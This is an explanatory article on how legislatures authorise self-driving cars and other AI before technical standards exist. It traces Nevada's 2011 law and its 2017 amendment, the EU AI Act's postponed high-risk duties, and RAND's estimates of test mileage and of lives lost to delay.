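# Laws that authorise AI before its technical standards exist

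## What does it mean to authorise AI before technical standards exist?

Legislatures often regulate a new technology in two steps. They first pass a law that settles whether people may use the technology and who will supervise it. An agency or a standards body later supplies the engineering detail, such as how quickly a machine must stop or how to test whether it detects a pedestrian. Nevada did this with self-driving cars in 2011, California followed soon after, and the European Union did the same for a wide range of AI systems with its AI Act of 2024. Years can pass between the two steps, and in the meantime companies, officials and the public have to act on the law without the technical detail.

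### From statute to standard

Seat belt rules are a familiar product of this method. The US Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the power to set minimum safety requirements for new vehicles, and left it to the agency to specify the belt. NHTSA did so in its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These standards also cover airbags, brake hoses, rearview mirrors and steering columns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

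The act of Congress in this example is an enabling statute, which is a law that permits an activity, or sets up its regulation, and leaves the detailed rules to another body. The delegation is the part of the statute that directs that body to write the rules and sets the limits it must work within. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a delegation. A technical standard is a written specification of what a product or process must do and how to test it.

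A technical standard is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. The seat belt standard binds car makers because NHTSA issued it as a regulation. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has no legal force of its own. But NHTSA has borrowed its terms for proposed rules, and a bill before Congress in 2026 would require the transport secretary to use or revise its definitions of the levels.

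A standard is useful in practice because it provides a test. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's top official, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A statute that demands only "safe operation" doesn't give manufacturers that certainty or give inspectors anything to measure against.

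### Permission and duty

Legal dictionaries define an "enabling statute" as a law that permits what was previously prohibited, or one that creates new powers, for instance for an agency (USLegal, *Enabling Statute Law and Legal Definition*). A single law can do one or both. For self-driving cars, it was unclear from the start whether there was any prohibition to lift.

While Nevada's bill on driverless cars was still before the legislature, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011) that he thought a car should be free to drive itself absent a law to the contrary, and that the bill would simply remove any doubt in Nevada. When the governor signed it that June, Calo wrote in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* that he knew of no law prohibiting driverless cars, and that this was apparently the first to sanction them officially.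 *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (Physics Today, 2011) pointed out that the law did not make the cars instantly "street legal", because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles still had to write the regulations authorising them.

Bryant Walker Smith, another legal scholar then at Stanford, worked out the case for existing legality at length. It begins from a presumption of the common law, for which Smith quoted a court ruling that Electronic Design's *It's time to clarify autonomous-vehicle laws* reproduces: "what is not prohibited, is permitted". The task is then to look for a prohibition. In a law review article, Smith (2014), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, searched three bodies of law:

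- The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that binds the United States, requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it. Smith considered this condition probably met if a human can intervene in the vehicle's operation.
- NHTSA's regulations did not generally prohibit automated vehicles or burden them specially, with the possible exception of one rule on emergency flashers.
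- State vehicle codes probably did not prohibit automated driving but could complicate it. New York required a driver to keep one hand on the wheel. Many states required "reasonable" and "prudent" driving, and it was uncertain how such words applied to software.

In an earlier essay, also titled *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith (2013) argued that Nevada, Florida and California had mainly regulated automated vehicles rather than "legalized" them. Nevada required special registration of both the vehicle and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, had no such requirements. Smith did accept that the statutes had some effect on permission, since "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal".

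Smith's later comments suggest that "probably" depends on who applies the law. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, an excerpt from a press interview, Smith called legality a matter of interpretation or "enforcement discretion". Smith said a state that favours automated driving may conclude that its laws already allow it, while a resistant state will likely conclude the opposite. State legislatures could not remove every doubt, because the Geneva Convention has the rank of federal law and no state statute can override it. The argument for legality is also strongest for an ordinary car with added software. A vehicle without a brake pedal conflicts with federal standards written for human drivers who brake by foot, and NHTSA did not propose removing the pedal requirement for driverless vehicles until June 2026.

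When standards are late, the effect of a law that depends on them turns on whether the activity was already lawful. Suppose a statute lets companies operate self-driving cars once an agency has written safety rules. If operating them was unlawful before, the companies lose nothing by waiting. If it was lawful, the statute bans it until the rules are written, and any delay at the agency prolongs the ban. Smith makes a related point in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, remarking that rules become more onerous once a state adopts a specific legal framework, and that such frameworks may be unnecessary. That view concerns burdens on developers. Pedestrians may still have good reason to want a framework, since a presumption of legality involves no safety test.

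### Four interim defaults

An interim default is what the law allows or requires between the passing of the statute and the arrival of the rules or standards. Four are common:

- *Allowed unless stopped.* Anyone may use the technology at once, and an official has the power to halt it.
- *Barred until rules exist.* Nobody may use the technology until the agency has issued its rules.
- *Duties from a fixed date.* Makers and users must meet the law's requirements from a set day, whether or not the standards are out.
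- *Duties postponed.* The law's requirements begin to bind only when the standards are ready.

The first pair concerns permission and the second concerns duties, so one statute can combine them. For example, it might allow use at once and add duties from a fixed date.

Suppose a company has a knee-high robot that carries groceries along the pavement. The legislature passes a statute on delivery robots and gives the transport agency two years to write a standard for braking and pedestrian detection, but the agency takes five.

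If the statute allows use unless an official steps in, the robot makes deliveries from the first day and the company earns money for five years without a written standard. Pedestrians bear most of the risk from the delay. If the robot knocks someone over in year four, there will still be no standard for how well it had to see. Without a test to apply, the official who can stop the robot must rely on judgement, probably after an accident, and the company can dispute the order. The company may eventually have to pay for changes if the standard requires a different sensor on every robot already in service.

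If the statute instead bars the robot until the rules exist, the robot stays in the warehouse for five years rather than the two the legislature had planned. The company pays rent and wages with no income, and customers go without cheap deliveries. The delay also affects who is left to compete, because a start-up with money for three years closes before the agency finishes, while a large retailer can afford to wait. Pedestrians are safe from the robot, but they may also lose if it would have replaced more dangerous delivery vans. The agency caused the delay but loses almost nothing from it unless the legislature or a court puts it under pressure.

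If the duties apply from a fixed date, the robot may operate, but from the end of year two it must be "adequately safe around pedestrians". For the next three years, no document explains what that means. The company must choose its own tests, pay for them and accept the risk that an inspector or a judge will later find them too weak. Much of the burden of delay is therefore legal uncertainty. It falls hardest on careful firms, because a cautious company may withdraw a good robot while a careless one declares its own adequate and keeps operating it. Pedestrians at least have a legal duty to rely on, even if its content is vague.

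Postponing the duties spares the company that uncertainty. The robot keeps running, and the obligation to make it adequately safe starts in year five instead of year two. But pedestrians go three more years without the protection that the legislature had promised them. A rival that bought better sensors early, expecting the duty to start on time, has spent money that its competitors saved. Companies that help to write the standard also have little reason to hurry if their duties begin only when it is finished.

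Nevada's 2011 law made permission depend on regulations that did not yet exist, while the EU initially set fixed dates. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission had asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonised standards, which are European standards written to support an EU law. Products that follow them are legally presumed to comply with that law. Both organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, citing the missing standards as one reason.

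The EU postponed the duties, but to new fixed dates. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published. If the others are not ready when the new dates arrive, companies will face the same uncertainty as before. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained more time.

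### Who regulates a car that drives itself

American states could pass laws on self-driving cars, but they could not freely write safety standards for them, because federal and state governments divide the regulation of vehicles and driving. NHTSA's 2017 guidance to the states, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, sets out the division. NHTSA sets and enforces safety standards for new vehicles and equipment, and manages recalls of defective vehicles nationwide. States license drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic laws, and regulate insurance and liability, and some also inspect vehicles. Manufacturers do not need federal approval before selling a vehicle, because they certify that it meets the federal standards, a method known as self-certification.

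Software that drives a car fits badly into this scheme. States examine human drivers before letting them on the road, so a state might reasonably want to examine a computer driver too. But the computer is also part of the vehicle, and federal law expressly limits states' power to set vehicle safety standards. In the same guidance, the federal transport department "strongly encourages" states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to it alone, and asks any state that goes ahead to consult NHTSA. So when a state legislature orders its motor vehicle department to write technical rules for self-driving cars, it gives the task to an office that normally handles licences and number plates, and the rules may come close to the limit of what a state may do.

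The Congressional Research Service counted 43 states with laws on automated vehicles by June 2026. By then NHTSA had completed one rule on them, a 2022 adjustment of crash-protection standards, and was developing ten others. No federal standard yet sets how well an automated vehicle must drive. Morrison said in July 2026 that NHTSA would begin by asking for public comment on "behavioral competencies", meaning measurable driving abilities, and hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Until then, federal rules mostly allow self-driving cars unless NHTSA intervenes. A manufacturer that keeps the steering wheel and pedals can certify a self-driving car under the existing standards, as most have done, and NHTSA can require a recall if the car proves unreasonably dangerous.

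State laws also need to define which cars they cover. Calo complained in 2011 that the Nevada bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle was circular, and that its drafters surely did not mean to require certification for a Lexus that could park itself. The usual way to do this is now with SAE International's levels, which run from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives, or supervises constantly while the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, the system drives under limited conditions, and the human must take over when those conditions end. At Level 4, no human needs to take over, but the car is confined to certain places or conditions, as the robotaxis in Phoenix and Los Angeles are. A Level 5 car would work everywhere, but nobody sells one. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems, which means their hardware and software do the whole driving task, at least under stated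 conditions.

States often also distinguish testing, in which a developer operates a vehicle to try it out, from deployment, which is use by or for the public. A state can set a different interim default for each, and allow testing on public roads years before it allows paying passengers.

### Arizona and Japan as comparisons

Arizona began with an executive order rather than an enabling statute. The governor issued it in 2015, after the bill that Smith mentioned had failed. An executive order is an instruction to the state's own agencies and needs no vote in the legislature. *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), written for Nevada's legislators, reports that the order set up a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. Arizona is a useful comparison because it had the same technology as Nevada and California at about the same time, but its legislature had not ordered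 technical rules to be written first.

Japan's personal care robots, which help older or disabled people move about, had no enabling statute of their own either, but their standards were slow to arrive, as in the American cases. In the week that Nevada's governor signed the bill, Calo warned that writing the state's rules could take "some serious time", since Japan had been promising standards for personal robots for years and had yet to release them. Japan's delay occurred without a statute, which suggests that passing the law first is not the only reason standards come late.

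## Why do legislatures not wait for the standards?

Engineers need to know how a technology fails to design a good test for it, and people learn much of that by using it. Keeping the technology off the market until engineers agree on a test can therefore make the test harder to design. Supporters of acting first also argue that agencies know more about engineering than legislators do, that firms invest where the law is clear, and that delay causes avoidable deaths if machines are safer than people. Critics reply that the public then bears the risk of an experiment it never agreed to join.

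### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of this timing problem is in *The social control of technology* (1980), where David Collingridge called it the "dilemma of control". He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as companies build it into products, sell those widely and make them part of economic life.

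The dilemma does not settle when a legislature should act, because acting early and acting late both have drawbacks. Collingridge advised making decisions that are reversible, corrigible and flexible instead of trying to predict better. A legislature can follow this advice by delegating the details to an agency, which can amend a rule without a new legislative vote. But this advantage shrinks over time as companies build factories and passengers sell their own cars.

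Airbags show how a technical rule can go wrong when an agency writes it before wide use. Nidhi Kalra of RAND, an American policy research organisation, described the case to a committee of the US Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). In 1977 NHTSA expected airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year, and it based its later rules on that estimate. It later counted 8,369 lives saved in total over the fourteen years from 1987 to 2001. The performance standard also required airbags to protect an adult man without a seat belt, so they had to inflate with great force. NHTSA attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to airbags, mainly because of that force, and small women, children and elderly people were especially at risk. Yet Kalra pointed out that thousands of people might have lived if airbags had reached every car sooner.

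The same dispute appears in broader work on AI regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can lead governments to neglect some risks. They argue that the first AI laws should aim to produce evidence by making risks easier to identify and study. On this view, a legislature can act early without knowing what the final standard should be.

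### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Developers could in principle gather enough evidence before release by driving test cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how long that would take.

They started from the human record. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people, a tester needs a clean run so long that cars at the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

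(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. No known fleet was that large at the time. Google had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

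The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths during the test. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. A car 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times safer would have about a 74% chance.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out harder tests and applied each one to deaths, injuries and crashes. All the tests in the table require 95% confidence, and the years are for the same 100-car fleet.

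| Event counted | To show the fleet is no worse than people, if it has no such event at all | To find the fleet's own rate, to within 20% | To show the fleet is 20% better than people (with an 80% chance of detecting this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
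| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The argument that evidence comes only from use is therefore much stronger for deaths than for injuries. A few hundred test cars could settle the injury question within a few years, and a legislature could use the result if it accepted injuries as a guide to deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, doubt that injuries are a reliable guide. They argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that one faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a whole fleet.

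Others think readers have drawn too much from the RAND figures. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post on robocars, argues that the press turned a claim about road testing into a belief that nobody can test the cars at all. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies alongside driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher says that design precautions give developers some confidence before the first mile, and that driving adds to it. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

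Fleets have grown since Koopman and Widen estimated that robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, a little under half of 275 million. At Kalra and Paddock's assumed pace, 10,000 cars would cover all 275 million miles in about 46 days. Evidence therefore builds up much faster after deployment than before it, which is the main reason for not waiting. But Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that each software update, equipment change or new operating area can make past mileage less predictive. In January 2026 the transport writer David Zipper published an article titled *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

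### What delegation offers legislators

If a legislature wrote a braking distance into a statute, it would have to vote again every time engineers learned something new. It can instead delegate the question to people who can study it full time. Kalra told Congress that a safety framework for self-driving cars would require "extensive resources and technical expertise", and therefore thought the task belonged with NHTSA rather than with individual states, which would also produce a patchwork of rules.

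Even expert regulators need data to write a safety standard. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*, the current process requires fairly mature technology, with performance consistent enough to measure in a laboratory. NHTSA is still working on battery fires after two decades of research and standards development. Standards for automated vehicles could take longer. Reason Foundation's *Should automated vehicle regulations precede technical standardization* reports that people interviewed by RAND thought perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the fleet would have to be automated before there was enough data for regulation. In the United States, that means tens of millions of vehicles. A country that barred automated vehicles until it had rules based on such data would have to rely on data from countries that allowed them. A single state can wait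 more easily, provided neighbouring states allow the vehicles first.

States and cities also have a commercial reason to move early. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes many cities competing to host tests in hopes of a share of a market that forecasters put at $42 billion by 2025. A statute helps a state compete even if the activity was probably lawful already, because investors prefer explicit permission to a legal argument that the activity is allowed. A state loses this advantage if its statute makes companies wait for rules that have not been written.

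Industry may want oversight as well as permission, as Kalra illustrated with early aviation. In the 1920s American commercial flights had one death per 13,500 miles, while the government's Air Mail Service, with its strict safety programme, had one per 789,000. That record helped persuade the commercial industry to ask for regulation, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The rules then needed decades of revision.

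### How many lives delay might cost

Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* calculates that an 80% cut would save more than 31,000 lives a year. If self-driving cars can achieve anything close to that, each year spent waiting for a standard means many deaths they could have prevented.

Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, built a model to estimate the price. The user supplies the assumptions:

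- how fast travel grows, and how much ordinary cars improve
- when self-driving cars arrive, how quickly they spread and how much extra travel they cause
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them

The model in Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) calculates yearly deaths with and without automated vehicles. They stress that it does not predict how fast the vehicles will spread or improve.

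RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares, across 500 possible futures, a policy of allowing sales of autonomous vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early sale saved more lives in the short term in nearly all conditions, and in the long term in all of them, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In one pair of futures, cars that were 10% safer went on sale in 2020, became about 90% safer by 2035, and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. When sales instead began in 2040 with nearly perfect cars, the total was 580,000.

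In a simplified version of the calculation, the lives saved in a year are roughly the deaths expected without the cars, times the share of miles the cars drive, times their safety advantage. With 40,000 deaths, a 10% share and a 10% advantage, that is 400 lives. If the cars are safer from the first day, every additional year of use saves lives, so the short-term result follows almost directly from requiring a 10% advantage at entry.

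Waiting would be better in the long term only if the later cars spread faster or were much safer than the early ones had become by the same date. In RAND's example they did spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years rather than 40, but waiting still did worse. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might do about as well if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but judged that this "seem[s] implausible". *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, another blog post, explicitly makes the same assumption that safety will improve mostly with miles on real roads.

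Both assumptions are open to challenge. The entry condition requires someone to know that a car is 10% safer than human drivers before it goes on sale. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that demonstrating a 10% advantage would take about 51 billion miles of test driving, or more than 2,300 years for 100 cars. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had crossed such a threshold. If regulators let in a car that was 10% more dangerous than human drivers, more people would die in the early years, and any gain would depend entirely on later improvement.

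The assumption about learning is also weaker than it looks. Kalra's testimony described a "shadow mode" that Tesla had announced, in which the software makes driving decisions without carrying them out while a person drives. Engineers can compare the software's decisions with the driver's and learn from millions of real miles without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. Kalra cautioned that researchers still had to validate the method, and that it might not be open to companies without cars already on the road.

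Extra travel could also cancel out a small safety advantage. If cars that are 10% safer per mile led people to drive about 11% further in them, the number of deaths would stay about the same. The model has an input for this effect, but users must decide how large it is.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither had influenced the research. The conclusions were also more cautious than the headline number. Kalra and Groves warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. They favoured introducing the vehicles once they were more than slightly safer than human drivers, but before they were nearly perfect.

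### Objections to acting first

Unlike a robotaxi's passenger, a cyclist in the next lane has not chosen to use it. If early robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, the cyclist takes on extra risk so that others will have safer cars later. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and consider it ethically controversial. Because the future benefits are uncertain, they say a fair calculation should discount them. A death during testing in 2018 supports their concern about hurried development, because it came far sooner than human crash rates would suggest.

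Kalra answered that society already accepts this risk with teenagers, who must practise on public roads to become good drivers. The law limits the danger with a minimum age and restricted permits. Koopman replied that young drivers are a small share of traffic and soon mature, and that older drivers often compensate for young drivers' mistakes. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could become more dangerous for a long time.

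If the cars are safer from the start, the objection shifts from the total harm to who suffers it. Koopman imagines a country where driverless cars cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call that a success. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar point about cyclists, and adds that acceptable behaviour may be necessary for public trust.

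Koopman therefore wants several minimum conditions met together, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group and driving as defensive as a competent professional's. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* has some sympathy with a professional standard but objects that it depends on "reasonableness", which nobody has explained for a machine. Zipper questions the whole comparison, arguing that even if the cars prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, so the harm from delaying them depends on what else a government does in the meantime.

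Early rules can also favour the first companies to enter the market. An agency with little data must learn from existing vehicles, and may write their features into its tests. Those features can stay there for a long time. For example, many federal test procedures still assume a driver's seat and a steering wheel. This is a reason to delay detailed design rules, but Koopman and Widen argue that it does not justify having no standards. The industry standards they recommend require companies to analyse hazards and reduce risks, but let them choose the technology. In 2017 Kalra considered one of these, ISO 26262, hard to apply because it assumed a human driver who could correct errors. Koopman and Widen also list newer standards, including ANSI/UL 4600. They find it remarkable that US law has never required car makers to follow their own industry's safety standards.

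Without a binding standard, an agency may also have little to enforce. NHTSA can still order recalls, but Koopman observes that these usually target an identifiable fault, such as a steering wheel that comes off. A car that crashes more often than others for no clear reason can stay on the road. The legal scholar Matthew Wansley is more hopeful. In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (2024), he describes NHTSA's approach as a bet that close monitoring and a credible threat of recalls will make developers put safety first. For this to work, he would require every new vehicle to send safety data and receive updates remotely, make crash reporting universal, and use recalls to restrict where a dangerous system may drive until its developer has safer code. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, goes further and suggests that NHTSA could revise its standards after each crash. Both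 proposals would let an agency learn from early use, but only if it has the data, staff and legal power to act on what it learns.

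## What became of Nevada's order to write safety standards?

Nevada's Assembly Bill 511 ordered the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write minimum safety standards for self-driving cars. The DMV produced a rule in under nine months, but the rule contained no test of how well a car drove. The legislature withdrew the order in 2017.

### A bill that Google asked for

The delegation fitted into a few lines of the state code. As Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2013) gives it, the department "shall adopt regulations authorizing the operation of autonomous vehicles" on highways. Those regulations had to:

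- state what a vehicle must satisfy before it may use a highway
- set insurance requirements for testing and operation
- establish minimum safety standards for the vehicles and their operation
- provide for testing, and restrict it to specified geographic areas

The department could add whatever else it thought necessary. The statute contained no figures and no definition of "safe".

The Associated Press's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014) traces the bill to a conversation at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2011. David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, advised a leader of Google's self-driving project to start in Nevada instead of California, where the politics would be rougher, and Google hired him. Google's cars had already driven more than 100,000 miles in California with a safety driver, under no law specific to self-driving cars. The company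 feared that if a bad accident prompted the first legislation, lawmakers could set the technology back by years.

Goldwater presented the bill's self-driving provisions to a committee that April. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011), Goldwater promised economic development at no cost to the state and said the DMV would handle safety as it did for every other class of driver's licence. Members asked about insurance, who would run the tests, and whether a car could take a dog to the groomer. None asked how the DMV would decide that a car was safe, and nobody testified against the bill. The DMV requested a start date of 1 March 2012 and a simpler kind of driver's licence, and said that with those changes it would need no extra money.

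The bill passed the Assembly by 36 votes to 6 and the Senate by 20 to 1, and the governor approved it on 16 June 2011 (Nevada Legislature, *AB511*, 2011).

### What the 2012 rule required

Nevada's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), numbered R084-11, took effect on the requested date. It treated testing and sale separately.

A company that wanted to test needed a one-year licence. It had to affirm, "to the best of the applicant's knowledge and belief", that each car:

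- was safe to operate on Nevada's highways
- had a separate recorder that kept the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision
- had a switch within easy reach for turning the system on and off
- would alert the operator to take over if it detected a failure
- kept its federally regulated safety features intact

The company also had to prove that its cars had driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, in varied weather, on different types of road, and by day and night. It had to demonstrate the technology to the department and show that the cars could handle the places where it proposed to test. In addition to ordinary insurance, it had to post a bond of $1 million for up to five cars, rising to $3 million for more than ten. Two trained people normally had to ride in the car, one of them in a position to take complete control. The company had to report any accident or traffic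 citation within ten business days, and the department could suspend the licence if it had reasonable cause to think the technology unsafe.

Before a dealer could sell a self-driving car, either the manufacturer or a private facility licensed by the state had to issue a certificate of compliance for its technology. The certificate covered the recorder and the switch, and stated that the car could obey traffic law. It also covered the requirement that, after a failure, the car hand control to its operator or, if no operator could take over, move safely out of traffic and stop.

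An inspector could check some of this objectively, such as whether the recorder held 30 seconds of data. But the rule set no stopping distance, pedestrian detection rate or maximum crash rate, and the affirmation of safety recorded the applicant's own belief.

The 10,000-mile requirement came closest to a performance test, but meeting it proved very little. The rule did not require the miles to be free of crashes, and even a crash-free record would have been weak evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would cover 10,000 miles without a reported crash about 98% of the time. A car that crashed ten times as often would still do so about 83% of the time.

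This mattered less during testing, because the two people in the car were the main safeguard. It could have mattered a great deal for cars on sale. The certificate required no minimum mileage, so a manufacturer needed less driving evidence to sell a car than to test one. The gap had little effect at the time because no manufacturer had a self-driving car ready for the public.

### Why the department finished so quickly

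The department had a draft by 6 October 2011 and held workshops in December and a hearing in February. Its rule was in force about eight and a half months after the governor signed the bill, though Calo had expected a long wait. Google received the first testing licence in May 2012.

The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles could work fast because it had set aside the hardest part of the job, writing detailed technical safety standards. In a statement attached to the rule, it described its requirements as administrative rules, distinct from such standards. It wrote that it had neither the expertise nor the qualifications to create them, but acknowledged that AB 511 required it to establish "minimum safety standards". Some carmakers had complained that the testing requirements were too vague, and wanted detailed ones like those they already used. The department planned to write more specific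 testing guidelines later, as internal policy.

The DMV looked to NHTSA for real technical standards, which it thought could take several more years. The legislature had passed the question to the DMV, and the DMV in effect passed it to NHTSA, which had no obligation to give Nevada an answer by any deadline.

The enthusiasm of Bruce Breslow, who then ran the DMV, and help from Google also mattered. Breslow had been fascinated by driverless cars since seeing an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair. He shelved other projects and moved money within the department to cover the $200,000 cost of researching and writing the rule. The staff panicked at first, according to the Associated Press, but Google knew the technology and was eager to help. Breslow credited David Estrada, a Google lawyer, with suggestions that made the rule far shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, who attended a drafting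 session, said "it wasn't always clear who was leading." At that session Google, rather than the DMV, answered suggestions from the car industry.

Google's influence had limits, though. Breslow later told legislators that carmakers, universities, insurers and NHTSA had also taken part. Police and insurers had asked for the data recorder. Several changes after the October draft also made the rule stricter. That draft, the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), set a flat bond of $1 million and did not require driving in varied conditions or keeping crash data for three years. The public still took little part in the process. Twelve people attended the February hearing, and the written comments came from companies, trade associations and one private citizen.

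Nevada's speed is therefore weak evidence of how long a technical standard takes to write. An agency with a keen director and a fixed start date can set up a licensing scheme within a year, especially if it gets much of its knowledge from the companies it will license.

### From "shall" to "may"

The legislature first amended the law in 2013 but kept the order to establish minimum safety standards. It wrote several of the rule's equipment requirements into the statute and required $5 million in insurance or other security before testing. It also protected original carmakers from liability for defects that a third party caused by converting their cars. Carmakers had asked for that protection in 2012, and the DMV had left the matter to the courts.

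By 2017 state officials believed that Nevada had lost its lead to other states. The Governor's Office of Economic Development sponsored the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2016), which originally required the DMV's approval before anyone could use an autonomous vehicle in the state. The office replaced the whole text shortly before the first hearing. Section 10 of the bill amended the delegation, according to the Nevada Administrative Code's *Section 482A.150*. The new wording, in Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2020), remains in force.

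| Subject | 2013 text | Text since AB 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The department "shall adopt" them | The department "may adopt" them |
| Minimum safety standards | The rules must establish them | No mention; the rules may "not impose additional requirements" on testing or operation |
| Test areas | The rules must restrict testing to specified areas | No mention |
| Certification | No mention | The rules may require a maker, developer or licensed facility to certify that a vehicle meets the statute |
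| Start of a new rule | No minimum delay | At least 180 days after adoption |

The ban on additional requirements is a bigger change than the move from "shall" to "may". If the DMV hired engineers who devised a good braking test, the department apparently could not require the test unless the legislature voted to allow it.

Cory Hunt, who presented the bill for the economic development office, defended the change on grounds of federalism. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2017), Hunt said nobody had a solid idea of the technology in 2011, so the original list had included matters that belong to the federal government. Under AB 69, the state would go back to licensing, registration and enforcement, and companies would self-certify their vehicles. Hunt conceded that the federal government had not yet adopted specific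 standards for autonomous vehicles, but pointed to its power to investigate and order recalls.

Several committee members were uneasy. Justin Watkins said they were being asked to "regulate in the dark", and wanted to start with rules for existing technology and add more as it developed. Michael Sprinkle asked where legislators could see the results of testing in other states. Jude Hurin of the DMV replied that Nevada collected reports of accidents and citations but no technical data, and that the department would not know what to do with such data if it had any. Ellen Spiegel wanted companies to publish their safety records, and mentioned Volkswagen as a reason not to rely on their goodwill.

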